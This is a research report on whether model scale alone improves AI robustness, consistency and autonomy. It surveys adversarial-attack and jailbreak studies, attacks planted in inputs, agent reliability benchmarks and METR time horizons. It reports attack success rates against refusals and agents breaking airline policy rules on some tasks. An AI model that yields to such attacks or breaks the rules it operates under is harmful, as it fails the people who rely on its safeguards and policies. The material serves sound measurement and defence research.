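The differences between the columns can't come from training compute, because the model is the same. They don't come from more inference compute either, since the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. Better context management isn't a new method as this report defines one, because it changes how people run the model and not how it learns, though OpenAI may have trained Astra to work well with it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

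Astra's results at different reasoning settings don't clearly show that more inference compute improves performance. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum, but the cost of the whole test fell from about $38,000 to $26,000, perhaps because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little.

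That leaves the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, which only OpenAI could explain. It would have to train a model as large as Astra with Sol's recipe, and one as large as Sol with Astra's recipe. If the first scored 15% and the second 25%, scale alone would have added about 7 points and the new recipe alone about 17. The other 31 points would have come from combining them, and there would be no correct way to divide those points between scale and recipe.

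### Scale as a precondition

Believers in scale have a good reply to the story of GPT-5, which is that reasoning training set off the gains after 2024 but years of larger pre-training runs had made them possible. Chain-of-thought prompting helps large models but makes small ones worse, as Jason Wei pointed out, so the method was of little use until models were large enough to benefit from it. The order of events fits this account, because chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning both existed well before o1.

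Khatri and colleagues found some direct evidence of gains from scale when they applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model than their usual one. The larger model had a far higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Compute also helps researchers find new methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for training its final models or serving customers.

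The reply is right about the history, but it doesn't support the last step of the argument from emergence, that more scale will bring robustness and autonomy without new methods. If reasoning needed both a large model and a new way of training it, a laboratory that only enlarged its models would still have lacked the training method. Once the method exists, smaller models can also learn to reason, because developers can train them on the reasoning of large ones, though somebody had to build the large ones first.

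Laboratories usually try out ideas on small models, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable or even harmful there. Lourie and colleagues found a modest example in the placement of a transformer's normalisation layers, where one of the two options works better as models grow. A method that would make agents dependable may therefore already exist in a paper that reported disappointing results at 100 million parameters, a possibility that should trouble sceptics as well.

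## Whether robustness and consistency improve with scale

Researchers can measure how size affects robustness by running the same attacks on a family of open models that differ mainly in size and comparing how often each one fails. Deliberate attacks are the most demanding test of robustness.

### Attacks on small and large models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two such families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They fine-tuned the models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, then ran automated attacks that altered each text to try to change the model's answer. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a failure showed a lack of robustness rather than ability.

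The effect of size on the Pythia models' robustness varied a lot across six tasks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, they succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On judging whether one word was longer than another, size made no apparent difference to robustness, although it raised ordinary accuracy from about 88% to 96%. The researchers tested the Qwen2.5 models on four of the tasks, and the results were no more consistent. Size seemed to help with film reviews but not with spam.

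Howe and colleagues found one task on which every increase in model size improved robustness. They gave chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests and measured how often an attack overcame a refusal. They think size helped here because these models, unlike the others they tested, had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it. If so, scale made the models more robust where developers had already trained them to resist.

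The researchers tested this explanation with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model, adds the altered texts to its training data with the right answers, and repeats the process. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, adversarial training that used only a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the model's original training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more compute overall, because each round used more.

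Scale helped most when the attack differed from those in training, but it helped the defence generalise only to fairly similar attacks. When the altered part of the text appeared in a slightly different place than in training, the large models kept most of the robustness they had gained, while some small ones stopped improving. When it appeared somewhere quite different, no model was reliably robust.

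Attackers can buy compute too. Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute, A, was needed to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose developer had spent D on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

A ∝ D^s

and s was below 1 at every size. Suppose that s is 0.8. If the developer spends 1,000 times as much on defence, the attacker has to spend only about 250 times as much to succeed as often as before. For the same spending on defence, though, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, a large enough model could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is the study's most encouraging result for believers in scale, but it comes from classifiers and a single kind of defence, and the defence has to be trained in.

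*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured how much compute it takes to attack chatbots successfully. Between Qwen2.5 models with half a billion and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests rose 20-fold for a compute-intensive kind of attack, but only 2.8-fold for a lighter kind. Much of even the 20-fold increase may come from running the larger model, which takes about 14 times as much compute per token. The improvement looks smaller when measured in attempts instead of compute. Within ten attempts, the compute-intensive attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the smaller model and 73% against the larger one. The lighter attack, which most attackers would presumably choose, succeeded on 99% and 94%.

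Training made much more difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through the stages of its post-training, using three kinds of attack:

| Stage of training | Attack success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | 100% for all three |
| After training on example answers | 31%, 42% and 50% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 52%, 75% and 67% |
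| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54%, 79% and 90% |

The first stage of post-training made the model much harder to attack, but the two later stages undid much of that benefit. The last stage was the kind of training that produced reasoning models. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that more of today's post-training can make a model less robust, which is a problem for the middle reading of "without new methods".

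### More compute while the model answers

Research on inference compute provides better evidence for the middle reading. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) concede that larger pre-training runs have done little, if anything, to protect models from attack. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on his field's record: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." They then gave OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason, without training them against the attacks.

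On tasks with a clear right answer, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models solved arithmetic problems or answered questions from web pages, with text planted in the input to make them say something else. In a few cases the attacks' success rate rose before it fell, apparently because models that hardly reasoned could not follow the attacker's instructions.

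Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. Many questions on sensitive subjects have a harmless version, and attackers could usually find a wording that the model's policy arguably allowed. Longer reasoning can't settle what a rule means if the people who wrote it left that unclear. For example, if a shop's policy allows refunds for "reasonable" delays, a refund agent may be unable to determine whether nine days is reasonable, however long it considers the request.

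In the same study, 40 people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without being told how long the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but it will not stop anyone determined, and each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

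Later studies found that the benefit is conditional. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them consistently less robust when an attacker had access to the reasoning itself. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the models that were already robust gained the most, and that differences in model size did not explain this. It recommends some training on attacked data so that the extra reasoning has some robustness to build on. Inference compute therefore seems to multiply the robustness a model got from training, and it can't do much for a model that has almost none.

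### Fifteen models over two years

Most users of an agent will never face a determined attacker. They are more likely to word a request oddly or have a booking system time out. Rabanser and colleagues, whose division of reliability into several parts this report uses, studied how agents cope with such everyday problems. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

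The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also did 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. (τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier study found errors in 24 of them.) The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

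Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predicting failure, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA. The parts behaved quite differently:

- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to it than others.
- Recent models were better calibrated, which means that when they claimed 80% confidence they were right closer to 80% of the time. They did not all become better at telling which tasks they had failed. On GAIA, some of the newest were worse at this.
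- Recent models broke the airline's rules less often. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from June 2026, GPT-5.5 still committed a violation of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.
- Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency didn't. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to do a task. The scoring may also contribute. Consistency is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that nearly always fails scores as high as one that nearly always succeeds. As a model improves on a hard task from 10% success to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it doesn't return to 0.64 until the model succeeds 90% of the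 time. A large model in the middle of that range would score lower than a small one that couldn't do the task.

The agents' scores fit this explanation. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of results from the same project, lists one agent that succeeded in 32% of its runs and scored 0.69 for consistent outcomes. Another succeeded in 81% and scored 0.65. The most accurate agent in the ranking, at 83%, scored 0.77. All these consistency scores are slightly inflated, because with only five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random would average 0.2 instead of 0. An airline might still prefer the first agent for the tasks it always gets right, but few people would call it the more advanced product.

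Sensitivity to wording had no obvious connection with accuracy. On Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 45% accuracy kept 98% of that accuracy when the researchers reworded the requests. Another, with 59% accuracy, kept only 84%, so it would have succeeded on about half of the reworded requests. With 26 tasks, small differences between agents mean little, but this one is fairly large.

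The overall gap between capability and reliability in the same results may be smaller than it first appears. The agent with 32% accuracy had an overall reliability of 0.69, and the one with 83% had 0.88. Accuracy was 51 points higher and reliability only 19, but reliability had much less room to rise. The better agent's shortfall from a perfect score was about three quarters smaller in accuracy and three fifths smaller in reliability. On τ-bench, at least, more capable agents also tended to be more reliable. On GAIA, reliability barely improved even among the latest models.

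Rabanser and colleagues tested models on each set of tasks with only one way of connecting the model to its tools, and warn that another might give different results. They also turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words where they could. Products often leave it on, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the chance that a model succeeds on a single run. Some now add pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all of k runs. If p is the model's success rate on one task, then

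pass^k = the average of p^k over all tasks

How far pass^k falls below pass@1 depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 80%. If it has an 80% chance of success on every task, it will succeed four times in a row on only about 41% of them. If it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^4 is still 80%.

Two recent benchmarks seem to show these patterns. *TaxBench*, from Rivet, an accounting firm that sells AI-based tax services, tests models on questions from the firm's client work. The best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, averages 78% on one run and 29% on five. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) tests AI agents on bank customer service tasks, for which they have to find the right procedures in 698 documents. GPT-5.5 passes 37% of the tasks on one run and 21% on four.

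| Test | One run | Every run | Every run, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, five runs | 78% | 29% | 28% |
| Banking, four runs | 37% | 21% | 2% |

The banking agent's failures cluster on certain tasks. The tax model's failures look almost independent of the question, but this is probably because Rivet calculated pass^5 from the single-run score instead of counting how often a model succeeded in all five runs. For every model, in each of TaxBench's three categories, pass^5 equals pass@1 to the fifth power, within rounding. Measured results would be unlikely to match so closely, because real questions vary in difficulty. If the failures of Rivet's models cluster at all, the true pass^5 is higher than 29%.

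Rivet's own best example suggests that they do. One question is whether New York follows a federal tax break on the sale of shares in certain small companies. It does, but most models said no. A client of the firm was getting quotes for removal vans to leave the state after three chatbots gave him the same wrong answer, and asking five times would not have helped him.

Sierra's numbers can't come from equally hard tasks. An agent would produce them if, for example, it always succeeded on about 18% of tasks, succeeded half the time on 38%, and never succeeded on the rest. A bank could use such an agent for the 18% if it knew which tasks those were. An agent's ability to recognise its likely failures therefore matters a lot, and it is disappointing that this ability has not improved more reliably.

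The banking results have also improved in a way that favours optimists. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 25.5% on one run and 9.3% on four. GPT-5.5 raised the one-run score by about half and more than doubled the four-run score. Sierra also changed the models' search tools, which may explain some of the improvement. GPT-5.5 searched less than half as often as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries, so it did not become more dependable by doing more work on each task.

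### The case for a reliability gap

*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that reliability grows more slowly with scale than capability does, and that AI is therefore unlikely to replace most office workers in the foreseeable future. The essay's argument has four main steps:

1. The usual measures of progress count how often a model can do something, and often take its best result. They don't show whether it does so every time.
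2. On ten recent tests of realistic work, the best models score far below 90%, which the essay treats as the first "nine" of reliability.
3. Effective compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022, and models are still unreliable.
4. Over the past year, scores on two tests that bear on reliability, Sierra's banking tasks and a test of factual accuracy, rose much less within most model families than scores on a general index of capability.

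The first step is right, and Rabanser and colleagues' work supports it. The second is weaker than it looks, because most of the ten tests report the share of tasks that a model completes, often on a single run. In one test, the best model fully completes only 3% of the projects. The projects may be too hard for it, which would be a lack of capability.

Some of the tests do make fair comparisons, and these are the essay's best evidence. In one, models completed 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information they needed. When the testers removed some of it, so that the models had to notice what was missing and ask for it, they completed 4% to 24%. In another, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96% to under 15% as the material it had to work through grew from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. In a third, the best coding agent's programs worked 73% of the time but were secure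 only 29% of the time. A person who can do the task under the easier conditions would usually do better than this under the harder ones. But each test is a measurement at one time, so we can't tell from them how quickly the gaps are closing.

The third step has the same problem. To know how much 10,000 times the compute improved performance, we would need the scores of 2022's models on the same tests. The fourth step does compare rates of change, but across tests that differ in difficulty. A model that improves steadily can gain 30 points on one test and 5 on another because the second is harder. The banking test is also one component of the general index, so the essay is partly comparing that test with itself.

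*AI's Reliability Gap* acknowledges that nobody can forecast reliability with confidence and that its comparison across benchmarks is imperfect. The evidence shows only that reliability has lagged behind capability on some tests, especially when conditions change. Nobody has established a general rate at which consistency or robustness improves with compute.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

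A believer in scale can reply that none of this will matter for long, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues agree that accuracy guarantees consistency, but only when accuracy is perfect, and they say current models are far from that. They expect researchers to keep writing harder tests, so models should stay short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other may fail on different tasks every time.

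We can work out how much room accuracy leaves for such differences. For a given average success rate, both the consistency score and pass^k are lowest when the model has the same chance on every task. That gives a minimum for each:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

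The maximum consistency is 1 at any of these accuracies. A model with 80% accuracy might be perfectly consistent or hardly consistent at all, so Rabanser and colleagues are right that accuracy is a poor guide to consistency at that level. At 99% accuracy, a model can hardly be inconsistent over five runs. The objection therefore becomes correct for consistency well before a model is perfect, although a company that runs the same task 1,000 times a day at 99% accuracy will still see about ten failures a day.

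High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. The agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" would get full marks on a test that used only the first wording. A model could also succeed on 999 of every 1,000 ordinary requests, and an attacker could repeatedly send it the one that fails. If capability is defined to include good performance under every change of conditions, then enough capability would bring robustness by definition, but we would still have to ask whether scale brings capability in that sense.

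### The errors that remain

Whether larger models become more consistent also depends on what kind of errors they stop making. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, while variance comes from answers that change between runs. If a model always picks option B when the answer is C, all its error is bias. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when mistakes have no pattern. They usually estimated it from at least 30 answers to each question.

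Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or grew, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to imitate a simple mathematical procedure step by step. As the networks got larger, bias (systematic error) fell much faster than variance (random error). The networks seemed to learn the goal of the procedure sooner than they learned to follow its steps accurately. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate this kind of incoherence.

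Users can see fewer random failures even as the random share of errors rises. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors, 20 of them random, and a larger one makes 20 errors, 12 of them random. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 60%, but there are eight fewer random errors. The study is therefore better evidence about which kind of error will remain in the end than about whether models are getting worse.

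Incoherence depended more clearly on how long a model worked than on its size. Across exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were noticeably more incoherent, although about as accurate. Setting a higher reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most of the models. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a model with a larger budget is better at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

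Random errors are at least easier to remove than systematic ones. The researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of the total. This takes ten times the inference compute but no new method. Averaging works for questions, but agents often take actions they can't undo. An agent can choose among ten drafts of an email, for example, but only before it sends one.

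A reader of *AI's Reliability Gap* proposes addressing that problem by managing unreliable models the way software companies manage unreliable people. One model would write the specification, another the code, and others the tests and reviews. They would share little context, so that most mistakes would be caught before they did harm. This could work well for random errors, because a second model is unlikely to make the same one. It would work less well for errors that the models share. For example, if the first model told a client to leave New York to save tax, the reviewers would probably agree.

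## Whether scale lengthens the work a system can do alone

The most cited evidence for growing autonomy is METR's chart of time horizons. It plots each model's 50% horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Since 2023 the longest horizons have grown from a few minutes to at least two working days.

### How METR measures a horizon

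Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.
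2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would, so it can't necessarily run unattended for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

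METR (2026) published the first five horizons in this table in January, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
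| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures for the newest models are therefore somewhat too high. The Opus 4.6 figure, from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), already includes the correction.

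The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR is running out of hard tasks. To measure a horizon, it needs some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

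That November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best available models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours, but he extrapolated this from another index of capability.

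### Steady doubling, with a change of pace

This series shows no clear jump of the kind the argument from emergence would lead us to expect. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, and steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. The pace has since increased. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

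The best candidate for a jump is Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, which Lee says is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first models with one-hour horizons required little improvement in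 ability, and the later growth reflects more improvement than it appears to on the chart.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizon estimates were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and if METR hired unusually fast or slow people, they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

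### What the curve says about scale and method

METR plots horizons against release dates, not compute. If the horizon doubles every four months and training compute grows fivefold a year, each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a roughly 20-fold increase in horizon. But developers also changed their methods over the same period, and the chart can't show what compute would have achieved without those changes.

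Data from OpenAI makes the strict reading of "without new methods" hard to defend. The company has published its models' pre-training losses, and the newsletter writer Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over that period the horizon grew about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to around 6 hours. Most of this increase therefore came without the falling loss that the argument from emergence relies on. Zvi credits post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Toby Ord suspects that the apparent lack of improvement in loss is a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years and acknowledges having had little held-out text to test on. If the data is right, pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the next few horizon measurements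 may show what a lower loss adds.

The middle reading has more support because it includes post-training and inference compute. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. Ord likewise warned that reinforcement learning compute started from a low base.

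Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had changed in the agents' behaviour. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The reasoning model o1 did this in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's, though the tasks it failed were harder. So part of the longer horizon came from recovering from mistakes, which is close to what people mean by robustness.

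AI systems may now be contributing to the pace of progress. In November 2026, METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that the company's progress was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from its own models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rival analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the models are helping researchers find better methods, which supports the loose reading more than the other two.

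### A half-life for agents

Most paid work requires succeeding more than half the time. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its half-life is the 50% horizon, T50. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

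P = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. The longest task it can complete 80% of the time is 32% as long as the longest it can complete half the time. At a 99% success rate, the longest task is only 1.4% as long.

We can check the first of these against METR's older set of tasks. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collects several of the figures:

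| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

All four predictions are too high, and the one for Opus 4.5 is more than three times the measured value. The agents fail at short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant. Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% but almost the same one at 80%, so a company that needs 80% reliability would have noticed little difference between them. The size of the Opus 4.5 gap may be partly noise, since the interval for its 50% horizon began at 110 minutes, which would lower the predicted 80% horizon to 35 minutes. But noise in one model's estimate can't explain why all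 four predictions are too high.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, which adds one more number, k, to the formula:

P = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original model. If k is below 1, the chance of failing falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the original model gives a success rate of 6%, a k of 0.6 gives 20%, and the human value gives 31%. On tasks shorter than the horizon, the order reverses. Even with a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, well above METR's 27. Ord says this puzzles him.

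### Reaching 99% without a jump

An agent could become dependable on long jobs by the same steady doubling, with no sudden change at any point. Suppose that a company wants eight-hour tasks done 99% of the time. How long that would take depends on five assumptions:

1. The best 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026. METR gives this only as a lower limit, at the edge of what it can measure.
2. The horizon goes on doubling every four months.
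3. Horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times at 50% and 80%, and METR expects the same at higher rates but hasn't measured it.
4. One of the curves below describes how success falls with length.
5. The company's jobs resemble METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Time |
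|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of failure | 550 hours | 5.1 | 20 months |
| METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon | 1,660 hours | 6.7 | 27 months |
| Falling rate of failure, k = 0.6 | 9,280 hours | 9.2 | 37 months |

Counted from May 2026, these three periods end between January 2028 and June 2029. If the doubling time returned to seven months, they would be about 36, 47 and 64 months long.

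On the first curve, each doubling halves the failures, so the success rate on eight-hour tasks would go from 71% to 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and then about 99%. With a k of 0.6, each doubling removes only about a third of the failures, so the last row takes much longer.

Nobody knows which curve to use. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. In Hamilton's fits, the 99% horizons from METR's curve and the curve with the falling rate differ by a factor of 20. METR's curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the other because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

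This path supports the case for scale in one respect, because systems would learn to complete long tasks reliably within a few years without any unexplained jump in ability. But new methods contributed to the trend it extends, and more of them may be needed for the trend to continue.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The fifth assumption is the most doubtful. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about replacing human workers, because its tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges much of the complaint about its tasks, which seldom punish mistakes, never involve working with other agents, and need little judgement about what a good result would be. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

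OpenAI now measures how its agents do on the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates these success rates without human help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were completing four- to eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, so the improvement isn't confined to benchmarks. But their success rate was much lower than on METR's tasks, where a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete well over half of the four- to eight-hour ones.

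Naam estimates that the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview reaches four hours at the same success rate, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

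Much of the difference in level may arise because METR bases its horizons on the working times of people who have never seen the code before. On some of METR's own maintenance jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A company that bases its estimates of job length on its own staff could therefore get a horizon one-fifteenth as long for the same agent. This wouldn't explain slower growth, though, and the longer horizon doesn't help the company, because it would otherwise have given the job to its own staff.

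Judgement has improved less than coding. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so more of today's post-training is least certain to help with tasks like these.

### Does the way agents fail change with scale?

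Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models can keep going on an easy task. They gave each model the plan and all the information it needed, so at every turn it only had to look up some numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. As in Lambert's arithmetic, a small gain per step became a large gain in length. This is some of the best evidence that size itself extends the work a model can do.

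But models also made more mistakes per step as the run went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of previous turns, later answers got worse. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A change in training and more inference compute could therefore fix it, but size alone could not.

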